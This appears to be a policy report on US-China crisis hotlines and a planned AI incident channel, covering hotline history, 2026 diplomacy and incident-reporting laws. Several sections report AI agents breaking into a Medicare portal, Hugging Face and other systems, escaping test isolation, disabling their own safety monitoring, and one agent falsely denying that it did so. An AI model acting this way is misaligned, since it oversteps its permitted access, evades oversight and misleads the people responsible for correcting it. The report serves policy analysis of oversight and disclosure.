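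Chinese officers do sometimes answer. In the autumn of 2020 they worried that President Trump might start a military crisis to help his re-election. Participants in unofficial dialogues passed the concern to the Pentagon, and Milley used the Defense Telephone Link to assure his counterpart that no attack was coming. When the call became public the following year, some American politicians accused Milley of going behind the president's back. Officers in either country can therefore get into trouble at home for calling a rival to calm a crisis.

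Freeman and McFarland contrast the call China accepted in 2020 with the one it refused in 2023. China seems to have welcomed a call when it thought an American attack might be imminent, and refused one when it was angry about something that had already happened. One success is too few to establish a rule, but the difference matters for AI incidents. If an American AI agent disabled Chinese hospitals, Beijing might both fear a wider attack and be furious about the damage, so it is hard to know whether it would answer a call.

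### Two explanations of the silence

American officials regard the silence as dangerous in itself. At a security conference in Singapore in June 2023, Austin said he was deeply concerned that China would not engage seriously on crisis management, and argued that talking would help the two militaries avoid miscalculation. This view comes in large part from the Cold War, when Soviet leaders answered hotline messages quickly and American officials came to expect the same from others.

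Austin's new Chinese counterpart, Li Shangfu, told the same conference that foreign warships and aircraft could avoid incidents by staying away from the waters and airspace near China. Many Chinese analysts similarly think that the American patrols cause the danger, and that a hotline or a code of conduct makes the patrols look legitimate. The phrase "seatbelts for speeders" sums up their complaint that, if something goes wrong, Washington can telephone, explain itself and carry on as before.

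China's political system gives its officials another reason to stay silent. According to Freeman and McFarland, officials below the top have little authority to make decisions in a crisis, and those who talk to a foreign government on their own risk accusations of foreign influence. They wait until the leadership has consulted the ministries and agreed on a position, which may take days. Until then, the official an American duty officer is trying to reach may not be allowed to answer.

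Some Chinese writers also describe a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain bargaining power. Since around 2000, Chinese military strategists have developed ideas about controlling a crisis, sometimes by escalating it. A state that explains itself early could lose that advantage, as could a leader practising the brinkmanship Schelling described.

Two Chinese academics attribute China's reluctance to the difference in military strength between the two countries. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the United States and the Soviet Union could risk being open because they were roughly equal, which China and the United States are not. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University writes that Beijing puts building and concealing its ability to retaliate ahead of reassuring others. Beijing also tends to see crisis lines as a distraction from political disputes, especially those over what it calls China's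 "core interests".

These explanations lead to different remedies. If junior officials lack the authority to reply, letting them confirm receipt of a message without answering it would help, as Ruhl has proposed for a text-based line. If leaders stay silent to gain an advantage, no change to the equipment will make them reply. The 12-hour wait in 2001 fits the slow workings of the Chinese system, but the refusal in 2023 looks more like a choice, since the defence ministry gave a political reason for it. Scholars can't settle the matter without Chinese records of these decisions, which Beijing hasn't released.

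### Would a hotline encourage risk-taking?

The "seatbelts" complaint is an argument about moral hazard, which occurs when protection against a loss leads people to take more risks. To see when this would matter, suppose that American planes make 100 close surveillance flights a year along the Chinese coast, that one flight in 100 ends in a collision, and that without a hotline one collision in ten leads to fighting. The two countries can expect 100 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1 clashes a year, or one a decade.

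Suppose a hotline halves the chance that a collision leads to fighting. If the number of flights stays the same, the countries can expect one clash every 20 years. But if the Pentagon feels safer and doubles the flights, they are back to one a decade, with twice as many collisions. In general, a hotline that cuts the chance of escalation by a fraction r lowers the total risk only if the number of flights grows by a factor of less than 1/(1 − r). At r = 0.5 the limit is 2, and at r = 0.9 it is 10.

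Beijing also objects to the flights themselves, even when nothing goes wrong, so it may prefer 100 flights under a dangerous arrangement to 150 under a safer one. It could hold this preference while understanding how hotlines work, so the United States does not answer the objection by saying that the line would make both countries safer.

There is little evidence that military talks lead American commanders to take more risks. They kept up their flights and patrols after China cut military talks in August 2022. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. However, American planners may have expected the talks to resume, and nobody knows how many flights they would have ordered if the talks had continued.

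The objection is weaker for most AI incidents. Companies are unlikely to release agents more carelessly just because American diplomats can explain the agents' mistakes to Beijing, and an agent in an American data centre does not challenge China's claims to territory. The objection is stronger for military AI, because a navy that could quickly explain a malfunction might be more willing to send autonomous vessels close to a rival's coast. China could therefore accept a channel for civilian AI and still resist one for drones in the Taiwan Strait.

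Freeman and McFarland would keep negotiating but expect less from the result. Hotline talks help the two governments repair relations after a crisis, even if they do not use the line during the next one. Freeman and McFarland's model is the regular meetings that American and Chinese officials began in the 1950s, when neither government recognised the other. These meetings may have been mostly shouting, but they continued until 1971.

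In November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed to resume the military contacts that China had cut the year before. In early November 2025, Pete Hegseth, Trump's defence secretary, met his Chinese counterpart and announced that the two countries would set up military channels to "deconflict and de-escalate". Freeman and McFarland call this a ritual of the relationship and expect it to have little practical effect.

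### The first AI talks, 2023 and 2024

Biden and Xi also agreed at the 2023 meeting that their governments should talk about AI, and officials held the first talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the Geneva meeting as creating a forum for discussion. The meeting produced no joint statement or project, and neither side announced an arrangement for reporting accidents.

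The two delegations had different purposes. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and brought officials who worked on AI safety and sensitive technology. The foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese side, with support from technical ministries. Beijing seems to have treated AI as another subject that could steady the relationship, as it had treated climate. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about limits on the sale of AI chips. Both sides still called the talks constructive.

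At their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs calls this the first time the two leaders had formally agreed on a limit for AI. The two governments did not agree on how to check each other's compliance.

After Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration showed little interest in continuing the talks and focused on chips. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported that the September 2026 meeting would be the first official one devoted only to AI since those talks. The two governments had gone more than two years without one, while AI agents progressed from short tasks to work that would take a skilled person days.

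### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The White House made no formal announcement at the time. Trump told Fox News that shared safeguards were possible but "a little hard" to propose to a competitor. But Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminal or terrorist groups.

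Bessent's protocol was meant to stop outsiders from getting hold of the models, so it would not have covered an accident with a system that a company or an army was using legitimately. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* identified another weakness in the plans for a dialogue, which would need agencies in both countries that could evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise action. Without them, it argued, approval by the leaders "produces a channel rather than a process".

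On 20 September Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, held trade talks in New York. They also discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. American officials announced plans for an incident line before the two presidents met, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (2026). The Chinese account, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI and does not mention a warning system. The public accounts suggest that the notification plan was an American idea, although China accepted it within a week.

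*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that earlier that month, Trump called fears of extinction from AI a "sick conspiracy" that would help China. Chinese officials and state-backed media accused Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, of spreading fear to help the United States. Both governments had treated talk of danger as a trick by their rival, but would now be asking that rival to take their own warnings seriously.

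### The two versions of the September agreement

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. When the visit ended, each government published its own statement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the passages on AI, which are nearly identical:

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence, or SI | Artificial intelligence |
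| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on establishing it |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next round | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| The incident channel | Both agreed to establish one | The same |

The White House also said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese statement kept "AI", as did Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The Trump administration uses the new term for AI in general, so it probably didn't mean to narrow the agreement. Still, two duty officers could disagree about whether a drone's simple targeting program counts as "super intelligence", particularly if one government would rather not report the program's failure.

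The two statements match on the channel itself. Both governments promised to establish it, and neither claimed it was already working. They did not define an incident or require either country to report one. The agreement requires much less than the 1963 hotline memorandum, which committed each government to keep its equipment running and deliver messages promptly.

The two militaries separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible" (Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026)). Keeping this promise apart from the AI agreement may have made each easier to accept. It also leaves no obvious channel for discussing a malfunctioning autonomous weapon, because the incident would involve both AI and the armed forces. ABC News said the Chinese statement gave few details. It also quoted Wang Zichen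 of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, who saw the working-level contacts as an attempt to make the calmer relationship last.

The military talks have moved slowly. Officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The Chinese defence ministry said the aim was to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation (Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026)). Neither account mentioned AI. In mid-November the South China Morning Post reported that disagreements inside the Trump administration were delaying the memorandum (summarised in Russian in Церковный's *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026)).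 By early December neither government had announced a signing.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest official account of the channel on 10 November, at a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition, Bessent says* (2026) reported. This is closer to a concern about misattribution than to his concern in May about non-state actors. He also expected the two sides to compare ways of keeping human judgement in command of the technology.

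EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the two governments were still developing the warning system, which would cover serious incidents involving each country's own models. It would cover the hospital case, since an American company ran the agent. It is less clear who should send a warning if criminals in a third country misuse a Chinese model that anyone can download, or if someone steals an American model. Both governments might know of the danger and each assume the other should report it.

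Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence", which he mentioned alongside farm products and energy. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. Xinhua's account did not mention the incident channel, the November round of the AI dialogue or any agreement about weapons.

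The claim that the presidents agreed on military AI comes from Bessent, who made it on CNBC the next day. His remarks, as carried by AsiaOne, contain at least two different rules. The broader rule is that humans should take part in any military decision that AI makes, while the narrower one is only that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Bessent repeated the narrower rule later in the interview, when he said that no major operation should begin without a human.

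The broad rule would require a person to take part each time a defensive system chose which incoming missile to shoot down, while the narrow rule would allow a general to approve an attack and then let a swarm of drones choose its own targets. Bessent did not explain what "involved" or "major" meant, and he mentioned "other safeguards" without describing them. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out on 28 November in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

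If both leaders accept even the narrow rule, they will have gone further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. Chinese officials have not publicly confirmed the rule as Bessent worded it, although Xi's remark about human control is compatible with it. The rule would also do little about accidents. If a patrol drone lost contact with its operators and rammed a ship, the collision would not count as a "major military action", so a government could keep its promise and still alarm the other.

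In Shenzhen, Trump also opposed global rules that might hold AI back, while Xi asked for coordination on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). They did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026)). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in foreign data centres. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI.

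That may be optimistic, given how the channel came about. Bessent and He Lifeng negotiate on trade as well as AI, so AI gets the attention of two officials who can speak directly to their presidents. That would help in a system where junior staff cannot speak on their own authority. But it also means the next trade dispute could disrupt the channel. After Pelosi visited Taiwan, China suspended climate talks along with military ones, although climate was unrelated to the visit.

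### What the two governments have made public

As of early December 2026, most of the working details were unknown:

| Question | What officials have said | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold | The incident must be "serious" | A definition, a scale or any examples |
| Systems covered | Each country's own models | Whether this includes stolen models or copies run abroad |
| Operators | Nothing | The offices and duty staff at each end |
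| Response time | Warnings should be prompt | Any deadline for sending, acknowledging or answering one |
| Military systems | A separate military memorandum is planned | Whether either arrangement covers AI weapons |
| Tests and use | Nothing | Whether the line is open, and whether anyone has tried it |

Bessent is the only source for the entries on the threshold, the systems covered and the response time, and China may not interpret them as he does. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported two days before the Shenzhen meeting that officials had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The older hotlines suggest that it is harder to settle what happens after an alert than who staffs the channel. China had already agreed to the Defense Telephone Link and had staff who could receive a call in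 2023, but its defence minister declined it.

The two governments may have settled some details of the AI channel privately. They have reasons to keep a few of them secret, such as the terminals' network addresses, but publishing a threshold or naming an office would reveal very little. American and Soviet negotiators published their hotline memorandum in 1963, including an annex on the cable routes and equipment, and the line opened ten weeks after they signed it. Ten weeks after the September 2026 agreement, neither Washington nor Beijing had announced that the AI channel was working. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

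## How a warning gets from a developer to its own government and military

Officials in Washington can warn Beijing about a runaway American AI agent only if they know about it, and they will usually depend on its developer to tell them. After the Medicare breach, Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet stressed in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* that developers have "the greatest visibility" of how their models behave.

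Governments still can't count on hearing from developers. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, traces how the public learned of that year's AI agent incidents. The news came from independent researchers, AI companies, government testers and firms that agents had broken into. None of the incidents came to light through a legally required report.

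### The Medicare breach, from break-in to prime minister

According to Information Age, OpenAI's agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it broke into the Medicare statistics portal on 19 June 2026. OpenAI says it found the activity only in mid-August, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It started that review because other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, and without that more conspicuous break-in it might never have searched the June records.

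The company then took about four weeks to tell Australia. It later said that it had wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account, but that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Sam Altman, its chief executive, met Richard Marles, Australia's acting prime minister, that September. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian.

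| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident could have shortened only the 29 days after discovery. OpenAI would have had to write by 27 August under a 15-day limit, or by 15 August under a 72-hour limit, which was already 57 days after the break-in. To avoid most of the delay before discovery, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents better. In the hospital case, a similar delay in discovery would make every later step irrelevant.

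Australia was responsible for the last nine days of the delay. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, checked the tip-off inbox once a day. They found the email on a Friday afternoon, began testing its claims on Monday, and on Tuesday confirmed the weakness and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency. OpenAI's email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but Services Australia did not ask the company for details until 22 September. Government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before ministers were ready.

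PM&C found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, but it also criticised the government's procedures, which officials had designed and tested for malicious cyber activity. The procedures worked less well for an AI agent that had acted without a malicious operator. Officials did not consider the incident's wider implications early on because nobody was sure whether it was new. Officials who treat a runaway agent as a routine software flaw will fix the flaw and see no reason to contact a foreign ministry.

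*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to find such gaps in advance. Planners imagine a case, such as an unreleased model copying itself to rented computers, and ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible and what powers that agency would need to stop it. When the researchers tried the method, they judged that existing institutions could partly cope with AI-enabled cyber and biological threats, but less well with loss of control. This result fits what happened in Canberra, but it is only suggestive, because they rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities and relied mostly on their own judgement.

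Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). On 28 September, the company apologised, named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed, and set up an Australian taskforce on AI cyber risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company had new measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

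OpenAI described some of its measures in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These controls should make another Medicare breach less likely, but they would not by themselves make the company write to a government sooner.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations from a review by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. One asks it to consider mandatory, time-limited reporting of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents that agents cause. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government would create a safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks. But *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (EconoTimes,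 2026) notes that the review itself created no duty and set no start date. Legislation may follow in 2027.

### Other agent incidents in 2026

The Medicare breach was one of many. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The best known was the break-in at Hugging Face, which nobody had told the agents to target. It happened while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's.

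Companies handled these incidents differently. OpenAI published a technical report on Hugging Face and let outsiders investigate. Anthropic published a report on its own agents' break-ins. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public almost two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Fischer and Presta (2026) use these cases in *AI Goes Off Script* to argue that companies still largely decide for themselves how, when and what to report.

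Some failures have no outside victim who could report them. On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which its AI agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

The published cases include only what companies found and chose to release, and OpenAI found many of its cases by searching for them, so they don't show how often agents misbehave. The cause is also disputed. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames faulty testing environments that companies could have secured by following years-old cybersecurity standards, and doubts that the models outwitted their developers. If Thallam is right, a company could often explain an incident to its government fairly quickly, because engineers can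 diagnose a badly isolated test faster than a model's motives.

### What the reporting laws require

No US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its AI agent has broken out, so the reporting duties in the US come from state law. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord in September 2026 that commits them to several layers of controls and audits, but it is not a law requiring them to report such incidents.

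| Rule | What counts | Who receives the report | Deadline | Sharing abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury from loss of control or stolen weights; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Officials may inform the federal government; no provision for foreign ones |
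| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Essentially the same | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No provision for foreign governments |
| EU AI Act, duty in force since August 2025 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Allowed with countries that have a confidentiality agreement |
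| China's cybersecurity incident rules, in force since November 2025 | Attacks, faults and other events that damage networks or data beyond set thresholds | Cyberspace regulators, and police in some cases | One to four hours for most operators | No published route |

Most categories in California's SB 53 apply only after somebody has been harmed. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. State officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The agent that weakened OpenAI's monitoring and denied doing so comes closer to the deception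 category, but OpenAI could argue that the agent's actions did not make a catastrophe more likely.

The report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description and whether the company was using the model internally, according to the text on CounselStack, a legal database. The list does not include whether another country is affected. The state keeps the reports out of its public records system. It may pass them to federal officials after weighing the risks to trade secrets and national security. From January 2027 the emergency office must also report to the Legislature once a year on the incidents it has reviewed.

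If an American company's AI agent disabled a hospital in a rival state and patients died, SB 53 would probably apply. The company would report the incident to a state office that usually deals with earthquakes and wildfires and has no role in foreign policy. That office could alert the federal government, but the law sets no deadline. The rival's ministers might therefore wait days for an explanation they wanted within hours.

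Few people involved seem satisfied with SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, thinks California should have adopted his stricter earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen the law in August 2026, and Newsom ordered agencies to develop new safety rules the following month, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends the law's basic design, in which the state lets companies choose how to manage risks, because they hold most of the technical knowledge, but requires them to disclose evidence that it can check. The report accepts that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

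**New York and Illinois.** New York's law shortens the wait to 72 hours but keeps essentially the same definition, as does an Illinois law that also takes effect at the start of 2027. No breakout so far has clearly met that definition, as Fischer and Presta observe, so a faster deadline would have made no difference to the incidents of 2026. According to the American law firm Davis Polk, New York's new office can accept federal rules in place of its own reporting standard. That would help if Congress ever set up a single national contact point for these reports.

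**The European Union.** The reporting deadlines for the most powerful general-purpose models come from a voluntary code of practice, as the AI Act sets no fixed number of days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, and Meta has refused. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. The company can therefore report before it understands the cause, which OpenAI was reluctant to do in August.

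OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, but it may not have had to, because the attack killed nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure. The European Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding. The Act also exempts research and testing on models before their release, and some lawyers think this exemption covers the recent cases, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). Many of the year's incidents happened in internal tests, so under that reading developers would not have to report much of what a government most needs to hear about.

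Accounts of the EU's response differ. Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, so the earlier steps were probably informal requests for information.

**China.** Karson and Koh note that China's 2025 National Emergency Response Plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. The plan sets out how officials should prepare and respond, while companies' detailed reporting duties come from rules that the Cyberspace Administration issued in September 2025. These rules cover software faults as well as attacks, and apply to incidents such as a leak of more than a million people's data or direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000).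 Operators of critical infrastructure must report within an hour, and most other companies within four. Regulators must pass the worst cases to Beijing within another hour.

Under the written rules, the Chinese government would learn of a serious network failure weeks sooner than the US government would. But China's rules assess incidents by damage to networks and data, so they might not cover a model that deceived its developers in a laboratory. It is also unclear whether they apply when a Chinese AI agent causes damage abroad.

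Chinese law also discourages companies from warning foreigners directly. A 2021 regulation forbids people who find an undisclosed software flaw from telling any foreign organisation except the product's maker. A Chinese company might have broken the law by sending the email OpenAI sent about a weakness in an Australian agency's server. A Chinese developer that wanted to warn a foreign hospital would be safer going through its own government, but this would take longer and give officials a chance to withhold the message.

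The EU is the only one of these authorities with an explicit legal route for sharing confidential reports abroad, and that route suits friendly regulators better than rivals. In the United States, officials would have to decide case by case, during the emergency, whether a company's report could be sent to Beijing.

### Near misses, lawsuits and secrets

All four sets of rules focus mostly on harm that has already happened. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a 2025 framework, uses a wider definition that includes near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. GovAI recommends that the law cover near misses as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Such a law would have covered both the Medicare and the Hugging Face break-ins.

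A wider reporting duty could lead an emergency office with a small staff to miss a serious case, because a large company's agents may do something odd thousands of times a day. Regulators could reduce the problem by asking for monthly summaries of minor cases and immediate notice only when an agent has entered somebody else's system.

Companies also have a legal reason to wait, because an early report may turn out to be wrong and a plaintiff could use it as evidence in court. The criminal risk in the United States seems small, because the main federal hacking law requires proof that someone intended the unauthorised access, but civil claims are harder to predict. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a safe harbour, a promise that companies will not face liability for what they report. It also suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join a reporting scheme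 and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith.

American aviation has used a limited safe harbour since the 1970s. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a NASA-run system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. An AI version would need similar limits, or a careless company could escape blame just by reporting a violation. GovAI proposes starting with a trial, paired with independent investigations and rules about which records companies must keep.

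Trade secrets are also an obstacle, because a full account of an incident may reveal how a company trains an unreleased model. Governments can partly avoid this problem, since an official trying to prevent retaliation doesn't need most of that detail. For a first message, it would be enough to report which agent acted, that nobody ordered it to attack, and whether it has stopped.

### What companies tell one another

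If one company finds that its agents can escape a common type of test environment, its competitors are probably at risk too. The main place for sharing such findings is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about flaws that could compromise AI safety or security, unauthorised access to frontier models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, says it is unclear how much they have used the agreement.

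The 2025 agreement was not designed for an agent that breaks into a foreign government's website. Other companies could learn from a warning about the break-in, but only the affected government could use it to avoid blaming the wrong culprit. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) treats sharing, reporting and response as separate activities, and a company could be good at sharing information while neglecting to report incidents. The Forum also has no Chinese members, so American and Chinese engineers cannot use it to warn each other.

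The US government's AI Action Plan proposed a dedicated sharing centre in July 2025, led by the Department of Homeland Security. American banks have run a similar centre for cyber threats since 1999. A centre's staff can remove a member's name from a report before passing it on, which makes contributing less embarrassing. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted more than 20 people from industry, government and research, who ranked information and incident sharing second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, but a sharing centre would not obviously benefit those companies more than others.

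Competition law makes lawyers cautious about meetings between rivals. US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law, and Congress explicitly protected it in 2015. That protection lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress renewed it temporarily. The protection covers technical signs of an attack, such as a malicious program or an exploited flaw. A company that tells its competitors its agent lied about switching off its monitor is less clearly protected, and an agreement among competitors to delay their next models would be legally riskier than that.

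Governments also hold information that companies need. Gekker and colleagues want intelligence agencies to share classified threat reports with AI laboratories, since states with large spy services may target the laboratories. Classification can also restrict who sees a company's own warning. Once officials have combined an engineer's account with intercepted communications, they may need permission to show the result to a foreign government, or even to the engineer. A company can make sharing easier by sending a short unclassified version that officials can forward unchanged.

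### Between developers and armed forces

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each to develop AI for national security. The agreements' full terms are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies must report a flaw in a model that soldiers are using, though the Pentagon's general rules give some indication.

A standard clause in American defence contracts requires companies to report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it if it affects protected military information on their systems. The clause would apply if hackers stole such information from an AI developer, but probably not if the developer's engineers discovered that a model regularly mistook fishing boats for missile launchers, because nobody would have compromised a computer.

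Older rules for defective hardware are closer to what a flawed model would need. In 2019 the US government began requiring many contractors to report serious defects in commonly used parts to a shared database within 60 days, so that one buyer's discovery could protect the others. But the rule exempted commercial products, and companies sell most AI models as commercial products. The Pentagon also used a flexible type of agreement with at least OpenAI and Anthropic, and most procurement rules do not automatically apply to it. These agreements may include their own reporting duty, but neither the Pentagon nor the companies have published one.

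Warnings from the military to the developer face a technical barrier. When an armed force runs a model on a classified network, the developer normally cannot see the model's logs. An officer who notices a strange recommendation may not be allowed to describe it to an engineer who lacks a security clearance, even though the engineer might recognise the fault from public use of the same model. Developers can station cleared staff with the military, but a few people cannot watch every command post.

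American forces have a good system for learning from physical accidents. Safety investigators can promise confidentiality to witnesses, including those from the company that made the equipment, so that they speak candidly. Deaths, injuries and property damage trigger these investigations. A decision-support system that wrongly reports a troop build-up may cause none of these, so nobody would open an investigation.

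The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons leaves a similar gap in testing, because it does not cover software that only advises a commander. For the weapons it does cover, it requires realistic testing before forces use a system and further testing after significant changes. A developer that updates a model inside such a weapon should therefore tell the military, which might otherwise rely on test results that no longer apply.

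Civilian laws do little to fill these gaps. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a company's federal contract, so secrecy terms in a defence agreement could override its reporting duty. China's armed forces have published even less about how their suppliers report faults.

If an American developer found a dangerous flaw in a model and withdrew it from public use, its contract managers might warn the Pentagon the same day. But no published rule clearly requires them to do so, or names the officer who would have to pass the warning to every unit that runs the model.

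## What an AI warning would say, who would send it and when

If an American developer reports a runaway agent to Washington, an official there must still decide whether to tell Beijing, through which office and in what words. Both governments have confirmed that they will set up a channel for AI incidents, as the Associated Press reported in September 2026, but neither has published a design. Researchers have published several designs, which differ mainly over who should run the channel and how much it should cover.

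### The proposed designs

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, has produced the most detailed plans. In one of them, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh start from four problems with the existing US-China lines. The lines are too slow, their staff lack AI expertise, the two governments have no shared definitions or procedures for AI incidents, and calls tend to go unanswered when relations worsen.

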